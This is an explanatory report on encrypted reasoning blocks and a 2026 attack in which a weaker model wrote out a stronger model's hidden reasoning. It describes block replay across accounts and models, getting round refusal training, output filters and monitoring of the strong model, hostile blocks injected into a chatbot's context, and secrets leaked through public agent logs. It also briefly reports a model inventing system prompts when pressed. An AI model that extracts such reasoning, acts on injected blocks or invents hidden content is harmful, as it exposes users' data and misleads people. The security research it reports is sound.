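# How weaker models were used to read the encrypted reasoning of stronger ones (August 2026)

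## What is an encrypted reasoning block, and why do users hold it?

An encrypted reasoning block is a scrambled copy of the text that an AI model writes for itself while it works towards an answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, send these blocks to their customers' software. The software cannot read the blocks, but it stores them and sends them back with the next request so that the model can pick up its earlier reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) reported that a weaker model from the same company could write out the contents of a stronger model's blocks in plain text.

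### The trace, the summary and the answer

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes a working text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers, so it doesn't have to get everything right in one pass. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, describes how Claude uses this text to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the approaches that fail. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, and customers pay for all of them. They can therefore tell from the bill how long a hidden trace was, but not what it contained.

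Customers can see a reasoning summary in place of the trace. For Claude, a separate model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. OpenAI illustrates the difference between a summary and an answer with a question about the capital of France. The answer is one sentence. The summary is a short first-person paragraph in which the model calls the fact well known, considers adding something about the history and art of Paris, and decides to keep the reply brief. The summary is easy to confuse with a trace because it reads like one, but OpenAI does not release the trace behind it. Even the summary is often missing, because OpenAI and Google return one only if the developer asks for it, and Anthropic has adopted the same default for its newer models.

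### Why the companies withhold the trace

The practice goes back to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which the company introduced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* on 12 September 2024. The software developer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's explanation in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI hoped to monitor the chain of thought, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. The model had to be free to express its reasoning unaltered, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or user preferences. Without that training, it might contain text that OpenAI did not want to show users directly. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison found the result frustrating because customers pay for tokens they cannot inspect.

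Anthropic was more open at first. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning. The Claude 4 models return a summary and put the full text in an encrypted field. Companies therefore choose how much reasoning to reveal, since the technology doesn't force them to hide it.

Competition is now a major factor in that choice, because rivals can distil a model, which means training another model on its output so that the second gains some of the first one's abilities. Traces are richer training material than final answers. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, but the trace shows how the model reached it, including the attempts it gave up. Panfilov and colleagues add that traces can expose a company's training techniques.

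Anthropic encrypts the blocks to prevent unauthorised distillation, according to *Preserved thinking*, a help article for its customers. The article describes such distillation on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic argues that a model distilled from Claude can inherit its capabilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The company also has a commercial interest in preventing distillation, but that does not make the safety concern wrong.

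A trace may also contain intermediate guesses, tool output, user data and secrets from the surrounding conversation, according to Panfilov and colleagues. A model may work through dangerous details in its reasoning before declining to give them in its answer, or it may repeat a password it found in a file. When Anthropic's system redacts part of Claude's reasoning for safety reasons, the API may return that part as encrypted data with no readable text.

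### One session, step by step

Blocks of this kind travel through the API, the interface through which a program rather than a person in a chat window sends requests to a model. An API can work in a "stateless" mode, in which the server keeps no record of the conversation between requests. Every request must then carry the whole conversation so far. A turn is one exchange, from the user's message to the model's finished reply, and a session is a continuing series of turns. OpenAI gives developers a two-turn example about a software bug, and it shows the path of a block well:

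1. The user's software sends the first message, which asks the model to inspect a code repository and identify the likely bug.
2. The model writes its reasoning trace and then its answer.
3. The company's server encrypts the trace with a secret key that stays with the company. It sends back the answer, the encrypted block and, if the developer asked for one, a summary.
4. The software shows the answer to the user and saves everything it received.
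5. The user asks the model to patch the bug and explain the change. The software sends a new request containing the first message, the encrypted block, the first answer and the new message.
6. The server decrypts the block and puts the recovered trace back into the model's context, meaning the text that the model reads before it writes. The model can now fix the bug without having to work out again where it was.

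The readable trace exists only on the company's side, in steps 2 and 6. The user's computer only ever holds the encrypted version. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, Patrick McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved on his disk. He found a 600-character string and no readable text.

By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's small Haiku models up to Claude Haiku 4.5 ignore the reasoning of earlier turns. But a block also matters within a single turn, when the model calls an outside tool and waits for the result. In an example from Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, a user asks a model to check a flight's status and, if the flight is late, book a taxi for two hours before departure. The model requests the status and stops. The software returns the news of a delay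 along with the block, and the model resumes its reasoning and books the taxi. Google Cloud compares the block to a "save state", the file that lets a player resume a video game. The Gemini 3 models return an error if the software leaves out a required block after such a tool call.

The three companies use different names for broadly the same object. Anthropic calls the encrypted field a "signature", and Google's *Gemini thinking* calls it a "thought signature", but both fields contain the reasoning itself, not just proof of who wrote it.

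| Company | Its name for the block | What it says the block holds | When the developer's software should return it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signature, inside a "thinking block" | An encrypted copy of the full reasoning | Always during tool use; preferably in other turns as well |
| OpenAI | Encrypted content, inside a "reasoning item" | Encrypted reasoning tokens | To preserve reasoning when OpenAI does not store the response |
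| Google | Thought signature | An encrypted representation of the model's internal reasoning state | Whenever the software manages the conversation history itself |

Google's wording is the vaguest of these, because a "representation" of a "state" need not be a word-for-word copy of the reasoning. Anthropic explicitly says its block contains the full reasoning.

### Why the companies do not simply keep the trace

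Some providers store the reasoning on their own servers if the customer agrees. OpenAI lets a developer store responses on its servers and refer to the previous one by an identifier. Google's newer interface works this way by default, and its server then handles the blocks without the developer's help. Providers hand the block to users who cannot or do not want to use such storage.

Panfilov and colleagues say companies hand out the blocks mainly to avoid the cost of storing reasoning for every open conversation. This is plausible given the length of some traces, but it is the researchers' interpretation. In their own guides, the companies put more emphasis on continuity and on customers' control of their data.

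OpenAI's documentation gives firmer support to a second motive, which is to serve customers who do not want the company to retain their data. Under an arrangement called Zero Data Retention, OpenAI treats every response as one that it must not store, even if a request asks for storage, so the server has no earlier trace to look up when the next request arrives. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a tutorial from soon after the release of its o3 and o4-mini models, presents encrypted reasoning as a way to help customers who cannot use the API with stored state. OpenAI does not want these customers to read the reasoning, so it gives them a copy to keep that only OpenAI can decrypt.

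Developers also switch models in the middle of a conversation. They may hand routine work to a cheaper model, or their software may fall back on another model after the first one refuses a request. If the second model can use the first one's blocks, it can build on the earlier reasoning instead of starting over. Google tells developers to keep sending the previous model's blocks after a switch, and its server determines which ones the new model can use. Switching explains why a company would make blocks that more than one model can use, but not why it would store them with the user, since it could also pass traces stored on its own servers between models.

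The stateless design requires a block to work when the customer sends it back, but not when an unrelated user does. Panfilov and colleagues infer from this design that blocks must work across contexts, users and models, which is too strong, at least for users. Several of Anthropic's newest models use a block only in the account that produced it or a linked one, even though customers still store the blocks themselves.

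### What the encryption proves

No company had published a detailed account of its encryption by July 2026, according to Panfilov and colleagues, so most of what outsiders know comes from examining the blocks. The cryptographer Matthew Green examined some for Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He noticed that the blocks grew and shrank with the amount of reasoning, and that the server returned an error whenever he changed any of the encrypted-looking data. Both observations fit authenticated encryption, a standard technique that hides a message's contents and detects changes to it.

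The first is secrecy. The server uses its key to turn the trace into a string that looks random, and only someone with the key can turn it back. The server also mixes in a nonce, a number meant to be used only once, so that the same trace does not produce the same string twice.

The second protection is against changes. The server uses a secret key to calculate a short code, the authentication tag, from the encrypted text and attaches it to the block. When the block comes back, the server repeats the calculation and compares the results. If someone has altered even one character, the tags no longer match and the server can reject the block. An outsider can't calculate a new tag for the altered text without the key. The tag can also cover associated data, which is information sent unencrypted, such as the name of the model or the version of the format.

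The model treats a returned trace as its own earlier reasoning, so a user who could rewrite the trace could insert conclusions the model never reached and steer what it does next. Authenticated encryption prevents this kind of forgery. Green tried to read or alter the protected fields and could do neither.

A valid tag proves only that the company's server made the block and that nobody has changed it since. If someone copies a block unchanged from one conversation into another, its tag is still valid. A doctor's prescription without a patient's name has the same weakness. The pharmacist can confirm that the signature is real and that nobody has changed the dose, but not that the person at the counter is the patient. An old block also remains valid unless the company sets a time limit. Google Cloud states in *사고 서명*, the Korean edition of its guide to thought signatures, that the signatures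 never expire, so that developers can save a conversation and resume it later.

To close this gap, a company has to decide where a block belongs and make the server check it. It can include the account, the conversation or the model in the information that the tag covers, and refuse or ignore a block that arrives from anywhere else. This is called binding. Every limit on where a block works also limits the switching and editing that developers want. Panfilov and colleagues point out that the companies could have allowed decryption only within the original conversation and with the original model. They found that, as of July 2026, most had chosen the simpler option of letting blocks work more widely.

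## What was known before August 2026?

On 29 May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green showed in Cryptography Engineering that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from customers other than those they were issued to. This was about ten weeks before Panfilov and colleagues published their attack. Green had moved unaltered blocks into other sessions and accounts without getting an error, and he had seen a model repeat something from inside one of them. He had not managed to make a model disclose content he had told it to withhold.

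### How Green came upon the blocks

While setting up an AI agent called OpenClaw, Green connected it to Claude and got an error message about the signature in a "thinking" block. A cryptographic signature lets the recipient of a message check who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it, and Green could not see why a model's reasoning would need one. He thought that if Anthropic protected the reasoning against changes, then changing it must have security consequences. He spent about twenty hours of a weekend on the question and ran many of his tests with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

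Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, a guide that developers could read in April 2026, already described the encrypted reasoning blocks, but Green had not come across this description. Anthropic told developers to pass the blocks back unchanged. Green first tried to alter them, and when that failed, he passed them back unchanged to places where they did not belong.

He did learn something about the format from his failed attempts. He thinks OpenAI's blocks may follow Fernet, a published standard for authenticated encryption, though he calls his diagram of them partly a guess. Anthropic's blocks are more complicated, with several opaque fields, and he found no actual signature among them despite the name. Replacing one of these fields with one from another block also caused an error. An outsider therefore could not build a new block from pieces of old ones, but could still move an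 old block intact.

### Blocks in the wrong place

Replay means sending an encrypted block back unchanged in a place other than the one it came from. Green replayed older blocks within a session, in different sessions and in sessions under a different account. Neither OpenAI's server nor Anthropic's returned a visible error. With OpenAI, he could also use a block from one model in a request to another. He reports no tests of Google's models.

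Moving blocks between Claude models was harder. Green writes in Cryptography Engineering only that the Claudes "got fussy about this". But when Panfilov and colleagues tested six Claude models in July, they found that each could use blocks from all the others, except that only Claude Fable 5 could use its own blocks.

Neither source explains the difference. Green does not list the Claude models he tried or describe what went wrong, so his attempts cannot be matched to the later tests. Anthropic's documentation from December 2026 states that blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, and from earlier models in those three lines, work in every Claude model. This agrees with the later finding but does not show how the models behaved in May. The difference matters because the August attack on Claude needed a weaker model that would accept a stronger one's blocks, and a reader of Green's post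 could have concluded that Anthropic's models were largely safe from such an attack.

### The inference of a single key

Green inferred from the replays between accounts that each company was probably using one global key to encrypt and authenticate all its customers' reasoning. If each account had its own key, and the server always used the key of the account making the request, a block from another account would fail the check, just as an altered block does, and the server would return an error. Green got no error, so the server must have used the right key even though the request came from a different account.

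This doesn't quite prove that there was only one key. According to Panfilov and colleagues, some companies include a key identifier in a block's header. A server could hold thousands of keys and use that identifier to choose the right one, without checking whose account the request came from. To an outsider, this would look the same as using a single key. Panfilov and colleagues draw Green's conclusion from their own experiments, and they too write only that the companies "appear" to use a single key. Replay works in either design because the server decrypts one customer's block for another customer.

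The number of keys matters more if a key leaks. Green raises this for customers with Zero Data Retention, who keep the encrypted traces themselves because the company does not store them. Green suspects that all customers share one key and that the company seldom changes it. If so, someone who stole the key could read any saved block from any customer. If each account had its own key, a stolen key would expose only that account's blocks.

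Green also saw a risk for businesses that build a chatbot on one of these APIs. If a hostile user slipped a block into the data that the chatbot sends to the model, the model would treat the reasoning in that block as its own and could behave unpredictably. He advised developers to filter what their users can insert.

### Evidence that a model read a replayed block

The absence of an error shows that the server decrypted the block, but not that the model used the text or even received it. Some models ignore reasoning from earlier turns by default, so a server can accept a block that then has no effect. Green wrote that a replayed block might be accepted but not "semantically active", a phrase borrowed from GPT-5.5.

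He ran so many experiments on this question that Codex stopped and sent him to an OpenAI website for security researchers, where he had to submit pictures of his driver's licence to continue. Most of the replays had no visible effect, but occasionally a model wrote something it could only have taken from the block.

In Green's published example, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, a nine-digit US government identifier, in a session on one account. Green then replayed the encrypted block in a new session on a different account, and the same number appeared in the output, although Green had not asked for it there. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the model had no other reason to write a social security number. Because the second session used a different account, the model probably did not get the number from a stored memory of the first conversation either.

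This is good evidence that a replayed block can reach a model and influence what it writes, but weak evidence of how often that happens, because Green publishes only one example and gives no success rate. The many replays without a visible effect are hard to interpret, since the model may never have received the reasoning or may have read it without mentioning it.

### What Green could not get a model to disclose

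In a harder test, Green had a model think about very sensitive secrets in one session, and in another he tried to make the model as willing as possible to reveal them. He found some evidence that the secrets ended up in the encrypted blocks. But if he had told the model in the first session not to show the secrets to the user, the model mostly withheld them, even after he replayed the blocks in new sessions.

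Green does not explain why an instruction from one session would still work in another. Models often restate their task while they reason, so the trace may have contained the instruction as well as the secret. He also writes "mostly", so there may have been exceptions, but he does not describe any.

Even a success would have had limited significance, because Green had chosen the secrets himself. He conceded in Cryptography Engineering that he had shown only that text he could get a model to say openly might also end up in encrypted form. He had not recovered another customer's data, or any reasoning that a company wanted to hide from him. He called the project mostly disappointing and asked readers to keep their expectations low.

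### How OpenAI and Anthropic replied

Green also reported that the length of a model's hidden reasoning and the time it takes can reveal information about a secret, even to someone who cannot read it. He sent both findings to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws.

OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce what he had reported. He sent the company his scripts, but by his own account he sent them too late. He does not say which part OpenAI had failed to reproduce. A model's visible reaction to a replayed block would have been hard to repeat, since Green rarely saw one. It should have been much easier to confirm that a block from another account was accepted.

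Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding but might change its documentation to warn application developers to be more careful. Green thought this was a fine decision, except that it relied on trusting those developers. He took the two replies as permission to publish.

Panfilov and colleagues give a different account, citing Green as saying that the companies had not accepted "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks". The quoted words are not in Green's post, and he attributes that answer only to Anthropic. In his account, OpenAI rejected the report because it could not reproduce the results, so it gave no opinion on whether they mattered. He does not mention reporting anything to Google. If his version is right, Anthropic had considered the replay problem in May and judged it harmless, while OpenAI had not confirmed that the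 problem existed.

Anthropic's judgement was defensible on the evidence Green could offer, because the only thing he had recovered through a replay was a detail he had put into the conversation himself. But it would hold only as long as nobody found a better way to recover a block's contents, and Green advised the companies not to wait for that. If they thought the reasoning was worth encrypting, he said, they should encrypt it properly and make sure that a block did not work in another session or account. He admitted that he could not say exactly what might go wrong otherwise. His advice did not mention blocks that work in another model. Anthropic has since tied the blocks of several newer models to an account and, for some of those models, to the preceding conversation as well.

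### The gap that remained

By the end of May, anyone with an account could have the company's server decrypt a block and give the reasoning to a model. Encryption therefore no longer protected the text, which stayed hidden only if the model did not write out what it had read. Green could not get a model to write it out. He remained convinced that some "secret incantation" would work, but he could not prove it, and he published partly so that someone else could try. A copy of Cryptography Engineering from 31 May already contains the failed attempts and the companies' replies, so he did not add them after that date. The failed attempts show only what Green could not do by then, since others may have got further without publishing.

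Green also could not repeat his one published success at will, since the number had surfaced unprompted. It was only one detail, whereas a full trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens. According to Panfilov and colleagues, people could already get some strong models to reveal their reasoning directly, but this could be costly, and the companies were making it harder through refusal training and filters.

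There was also no obvious way to check the result. Green had run into this problem when he tried to extract the models' system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. He concluded that GPT and Claude models have no such prompt when a program uses them through the API, but the models told him they had one and made up plausible examples when he pressed them. A model asked to copy out hidden reasoning could invent it just as convincingly, and an outsider has no original to compare it with. Green knew what to look for in his own test because he had chosen the number, but he would not have known what to look for in a stranger's block or in a strong model's solution to a hard problem.

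Green had found that OpenAI's models accepted each other's blocks, so an attacker did not have to persuade the model that had done the reasoning and could look for a more compliant one. Green does not report trying this, but Panfilov and colleagues tried it with weaker models from the same companies. On 11 August, Green added a note to his post in Cryptography Engineering saying that they had turned it into "a real working attack".

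## How could a weaker model read out a stronger model's reasoning?

A weaker model could read out a stronger model's reasoning because the companies' servers accepted an encrypted reasoning block in almost any conversation, often even one with a different model, and because the cheaper models were less strongly trained not to reveal reasoning. In a paper published on 10 August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues used both weaknesses to recover readable reasoning from blocks made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Green had earlier moved blocks between accounts but had not found a model that would write out their contents.

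### The researchers

The paper's eight authors are Alexander Panfilov, David Schmotz, Ilia Shumailov, Luca Beurer-Kellner, Joachim Schaeffer, Ameya Prabhu, Jonas Geiping and Maksym Andriushchenko. They come from seven institutions, as The Stack's *Stolen valor* noted. Five belong to both the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research institute that led the project, and the Tübingen AI Center. Four of those five are also at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and Prabhu is at the University of Tübingen. Panfilov and Schaeffer list MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, as an affiliation. Shumailov works at the AI Sequrity Company, and Beurer-Kellner works at Snyk, which sells security tools to software developers.

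The group ran its tests in early July 2026 with the access that any paying customer has. The experiments cost about $30,000 in API credits in total, so a small company could have afforded them.

### The published example

On Snyk's research site, Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the attack with a diagram of two sessions. In the first, a user asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime factor of 8,139,881. Opus answers that the number is 1,627 × 5,003, so the largest prime factor is 5,003. The user's software receives this answer along with an encrypted block of 36,180 characters.

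In the second session, the software sends the block, unchanged, to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, and asks it to write out the reasoning. Haiku's reply describes a search for factors. The primes 3, 7, 11, 13 and 17 do not divide the number, but 1,627 does, and the result is 5,003, which is also prime. Opus's answer had given the two factors but not the search.

The server had put the finished reasoning into Haiku's context, so Haiku only had to copy it out. Copying mathematics takes much less ability than producing it, so a decoder model can be much less capable than the source model and still copy out solutions to problems it could not solve.

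The second session in the diagram does not repeat the question, so Haiku could have learned the number only from the block. But it might then have factored the number itself, so the example does not show how faithfully it copied the rest of the reasoning. To test this, the researchers used many harder problems and compared the length of the recovered text with the number of reasoning tokens the company had reported. The two were usually close, although a matching length does not prove that every word is right.

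### Who decrypted the block

The paper calls the weaker model a "decryption oracle", which in cryptography means a system that decrypts messages for someone who does not have the key. The company's server decrypted the reasoning with its own key, as it does in a normal conversation. The term therefore fits the server and the model together, rather than the model alone.

No model had a key and nobody broke the cipher, though other descriptions are also unclear about this. Panfilov and colleagues write at one point that the model "(implicitly) holds the decryption key", and Anthropic says in its help article that users could get Claude to "decrypt and print its reasoning". To a user, it looks as if the model decrypts the text, because an unreadable block goes in and readable text comes out.

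This made the attack much easier to stop. Every block had to go back through the company's server, so the company could cut off access by changing what its server accepted or what its models would write. After the researchers reported the attack, they could no longer carry it out. If someone had broken the cipher or stolen a key instead, they could have decrypted saved blocks on their own computer, and the company could have done nothing about the blocks already in circulation.

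Haiku also could not reliably tell that the reasoning came from another model. A language model does not remember writing a trace, and the server supplied Opus's reasoning as though Haiku had produced it earlier.

The result is also less certain than real decryption, which always returns the exact original text. A model generates its copy one token at a time, with some randomness, and it can skip a passage or change a word. Panfilov and colleagues call their decoder models "fuzzy" for this reason.

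### Blocks that worked in the wrong place

The paper distinguishes three kinds of interchangeability, based on whether a block still works in another session, for another user, or with another model. Each has a legitimate use, but attackers can also use it.

| Where a block still works | Legitimate use | What it made possible for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Another session | Editing or shortening a long conversation | Building a new conversation around an old block |
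| Another user's account | Continuing a run that someone else has published | Reading the reasoning in a stranger's blocks |
| Another model | Switching to a cheaper model without losing the earlier reasoning | Giving a strong model's reasoning to a model that is less likely to refuse |

Because blocks were interchangeable across sessions, customers could take reasoning from the conversation in which the model had produced it and use it in another, though only if they already held the blocks. In the factoring example, the original session was about arithmetic, and the purpose of the new one was to get a copy of the reasoning. An attacker could also use old blocks to invent a conversation history, so that a model appeared to have already thought something through.

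The privacy problem arose because the servers did not check which user a block came from. People sometimes publish complete records of their sessions, including the blocks, so that others can check or continue the work. A stranger could copy a block from such a record and have the company decrypt it.

When a weaker model could use a stronger model's encrypted reasoning blocks, an attacker could get the reasoning from the weaker model and avoid the stronger model's own defences. No other Claude model could use Claude Fable 5's blocks, so an attacker would have had to get its reasoning from Fable 5 itself.

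The researchers present the three kinds from least to most permissive, but a company can allow one without the others. For example, Anthropic ties blocks from the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 to an account, but four other Claude models can read them. Tying blocks to an account protects people whose blocks have leaked. It would not by itself stop someone from collecting a strong model's reasoning about their own questions, since they can do everything from one account.

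### Refusal training was uneven

According to Panfilov and colleagues, the companies had trained their strongest models extensively to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. The models they had built for low cost and speed often lacked the same refusal training.

Refusal training changes a model's behavior, but it does not protect the model's reasoning trace when another model reads it. Once the server had placed Opus's reasoning in Haiku's context, whether Haiku revealed it depended on Haiku's training and any filters around Haiku, not on Opus's training.

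The decoder models' behaviour supports this explanation. Cheaper models resisted less than the strongest ones, though some did resist. Haiku 4.5 complied with the same fixed request throughout the researchers' main tests on Claude. GPT-5.6 Luna, which they used for OpenAI's blocks, took considerably more work. They describe Luna as more capable than Haiku, and it had some safeguards against this kind of copying.

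Anthropic has since acknowledged the difference between its models in a help article, which mentions restrictions on moving reasoning from advanced models to "less capable models with weaker safeguards". Its developer guide is less conclusive. The guide lists six models that may refuse a request for their internal reasoning and label the refusal as such. No Haiku model is listed, but neither is Opus 4.8, so the list doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was better protected than Haiku 4.5. A model can also refuse without using that label.

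The Stack describes the decoder as a weaker model without the protections that companies had added to newer ones. But the decoder was not always an older model. Luna wrote out the reasoning of Sol, a stronger model in the same GPT-5.6 series. A company can release a cheap model with weaker safeguards on the same day as a well-protected expensive one.

One of the paper's examples is similar to Green's test, in which models mostly kept a secret if he had told them to. Panfilov and colleagues asked GPT-5 to think in depth about an obscure chemistry topic and to keep the topic out of its answer. GPT-5 replied with a single word. Its hidden reasoning included a reminder not to reveal the topic, but Luna still wrote out the reasoning, including the topic and the reminder. So an instruction inside a trace did not always protect the trace, although one example cannot show how often such an instruction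 would have worked.

### Why not ask the strong model?

Asking the strong model directly for its reasoning sometimes worked, but an attacker had to get past both refusal training and filters. According to the paper, the companies filtered incoming requests and looked for matching strings of text in the output, so a filter could block the reply even if the model agreed to reveal its reasoning.

An attacker could also use the same request to get Haiku 4.5 to write out blocks from several stronger Claude models. Once the attacker had found a way to get Haiku to comply, a new Claude model was also exposed if Haiku could read its blocks. Someone who attacked the strong models directly might need a different approach for each one, and might have to start again whenever the company improved its defences.

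The researchers say on Snyk's site that their method worked reliably, unlike asking the strong model directly. That fits their account of the two sets of defences, but the size of the advantage is hard to judge without success rates for comparable direct attempts.

The weaker model may not always have been necessary. Anthropic explains in its help article that a user could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation that came before a block, but does not say that this required switching to a less capable model. If it did not, being able to interchange blocks across sessions was sometimes enough, and the weaker model made the attack cheaper and more dependable.

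### What monitoring could miss

A company that monitored only the requests sent to a strong model could miss an attempt to steal that model's reasoning. In the factoring example, the strong model received only a question about prime numbers, while the suspicious request went to Haiku. Panfilov and colleagues describe such decoder models as less closely monitored.

An attacker who took blocks from someone else's published session left even less to detect. The other person had already asked the strong model the question and paid for the answer, so the attacker never had to contact that model. The paper concludes that defences watching only the strong model "may never observe the extraction attempt".

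The company could still have noticed the attack, because each replayed block passed through its servers. It could have seen the same block arriving from two accounts. Some companies' blocks also carry the name of the model that made them, so a company could have noticed large numbers of Opus blocks in requests to Haiku. This pattern would have been hard to interpret, though, because a developer who legitimately switches from Opus to Haiku in the middle of a task also sends Opus blocks to Haiku.

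An attacker who wanted thousands of new traces would also have had to send the strong model thousands of questions. Each question might look innocent, but the volume could attract attention. Anthropic says it uses classifiers, automated systems that sort requests, to detect distillation. The attack avoided the most obvious warning sign, a direct request for the reasoning, so the company had to look for less distinctive ones.

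### What an attacker needed and did not gain

The attacker needed an ordinary API account, an encrypted block, and access to a model from the same company that could read the block and would write it out. According to Panfilov and colleagues, the attacker did not need an employee's help, a view of activity on the company's servers, or a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

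An attacker could get a block by asking a strong model a question and keeping the block that came with the answer. The reasoning then concerned the attacker's own question, so reading it exposed only what the company wanted to keep secret. Alternatively, the attacker could get another user's block, for example by copying it from a published session. That reasoning might also contain the user's private information.

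The attack did not give anyone the companies' keys or access to their internal systems. It could not fetch blocks from a company's servers or another customer's computer, and each block contained only the reasoning saved in it. An attacker therefore could not read other people's private chats without first obtaining their blocks through a leak or theft.

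## What did the flaw mean for people who share or reuse agent logs?

Anyone who published an agent log with its encrypted reasoning blocks still inside could have exposed passwords, keys or personal details that they couldn't see themselves. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public logs, and 328 of the logs contained at least one item they classed as private. They also demonstrated that reusing someone else's log can be dangerous, because a block in it could contain an instruction that a model could act on as if it were its own earlier thought.

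### Why developers publish agent logs

Unlike the finished code, a log shows how an agent reached its result. It holds the user's requests, the commands the model ran and the output that came back. The makers of Traces (2026), a service for sharing agent sessions, link to the log whenever they propose a change to their shared code. Published logs let others check or continue a piece of work, and they help researchers study how people use agents. SyFI Lab's *TraceLab* (2026), for example, is a dataset from a University of Washington group's daily work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The group hopes it will help engineers design better servers for such agents.

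Agent logs are also training data. Trace Commons volunteers collect donated logs in an openly licensed dataset because they think a few companies now hold most of this material (*An open commons for code agent traces*).

On 7 April 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, invited developers to upload the log files from their own computers "as-is" (*Agent Traces on the Hub*, 2026). In its guide *Agent Traces*, Hugging Face tells developers that logs may contain secrets, private code and personal data, and that they should review and redact them before publishing. The guide's list of things to look for does not include encrypted reasoning.

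### Why cleaning the visible text was not enough

To clean a log, a developer searches it for passwords, names and other sensitive data and replaces them. Scanners such as TruffleHog, which Hugging Face has added to its platform, can help by looking for strings that look like keys. But neither a person nor a scanner can find a password inside an encrypted block.

Logs can contain a lot of unreadable text. In *AIの思考ログは、暗号化されているから安全ではなかった* (roughly, "AI thought logs were not safe just because they were encrypted"), the Japanese developer jqit_suwa counted 5,419 reasoning blocks in the Claude Code logs on one computer. The encrypted fields in those blocks totaled 19.6 megabytes.

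Some redaction tools deliberately skip reasoning blocks. *pi redactor*, which removes secrets from what an agent sends to a model, leaves signed reasoning blocks unchanged because the company's server would reject them if they were edited. Any secrets already in those blocks therefore stay in the conversation. Grafana, which sells monitoring software, leaves reasoning blocks out of its redaction rules for the same reason. Both tools work on ongoing conversations, where the blocks must stay intact. Someone publishing a finished log could have deleted the blocks if they knew there was a reason to.

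### The scan of public logs

Panfilov and colleagues collected logs from Hugging Face and GitHub, looking for ones made with Claude, GPT and Gemini models that still contained reasoning blocks. They decoded 237,209 blocks from GPT models and 78,111 from Claude models. These figures add up to the total, so the results include no Gemini blocks, and the paper gives no reason why.

Language models then did the labelling in two rounds. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 read every decoded block and listed anything that looked sensitive. The researchers wanted this round to miss as little as possible, so it also caught many harmless things, such as dummy keys and the names of settings. It flagged 27,165 blocks, or 8.6%. In the second round, a language model checked 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found at least one genuine item in 1,028.

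Those 1,028 blocks are 0.3% of all the blocks decoded, while the 328 affected logs are 4.9% of all the logs. The rates differ because a log contained 47 blocks on average, and a single leaking block is enough for the whole log to count as affected. The leaking blocks were concentrated, at roughly three per affected log, perhaps because a model working with a password may mention it several times. If they had been scattered at random, they would have touched about 14% of the logs. The rate per log is more useful to someone deciding whether to publish a log.

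Both rates may understate what the blocks contained. The paper does not explain what happened to the other 20,215 flagged blocks, which the second model apparently never judged. Unless the researchers had already ruled those blocks out as harmless, some of them probably held genuine items too. However, the rates also appear to include logs from benchmarks (standard tests for AI agents), in which much of the personal information belonged to invented people.

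### How the published totals fit together

The paper gives several totals for the private items, and a reader who compares the abstract with the results could think they conflict. Panfilov and colleagues do not explain the differences in one place, but the counts in their appendix add up:

| Kind of item | All logs, including benchmarks | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in the reasoning |
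|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

The abstract reports 367 personal items and 182 credentials. The researchers' chart also includes 363 technical identifiers, such as web addresses and file paths, for a total of 912. Another 29 items labelled "other" bring the total to 941, or 704 without the benchmark logs. Each figure counts distinct values, so a password that a model repeated ten times counts once.

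Benchmark logs affect the count of personal information most, accounting for 163 of the 367 items. One benchmark, ClawBench, gives an agent an invented person's name, address, passport and payment card and asks it to do things like book a flight. All nine payment cards in the scan came from benchmark logs, as did six of the seven government identity numbers. The abstract does not mention that benchmarks are included, so its figure of 367 makes the harm to real people look larger than the evidence shows. Leaving out every benchmark log may slightly understate the harm, since the people who ran the tests could have left their own secrets in those logs.

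The 126 credentials from genuine sessions were 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys. An API key or access token lets a program use someone's account, and a private key can let its holder log in to a server. The personal information consisted mostly of 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 email addresses.

Only 330 of the 704 items were credentials or personal data, though Panfilov and colleagues write on Snyk's research site as though all of them were. Another 279 were file paths, which can reveal a username or the name of a project but are seldom secret. The researchers had told the second model not to count file paths, but they had also told it to accept doubtful cases, and to accept a whole group of values if any one of them was genuine, which may explain why so many paths were counted.

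### How secrets got into the reasoning

Sensitive values repeatedly ended up in the encrypted reasoning when a user asked an agent to anonymise or clean up a session, because the model reread the conversation and listed the values it had to remove. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5.2 Codex went through the API keys it needed to remove before the user published some code on GitHub. The encrypted block in the log would still contain those keys after they were removed from the files.

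A model could also put a secret in its reasoning while trying to protect it. In another example, a user pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the key into its reasoning, then wrote a reminder there not to repeat it in the reply.

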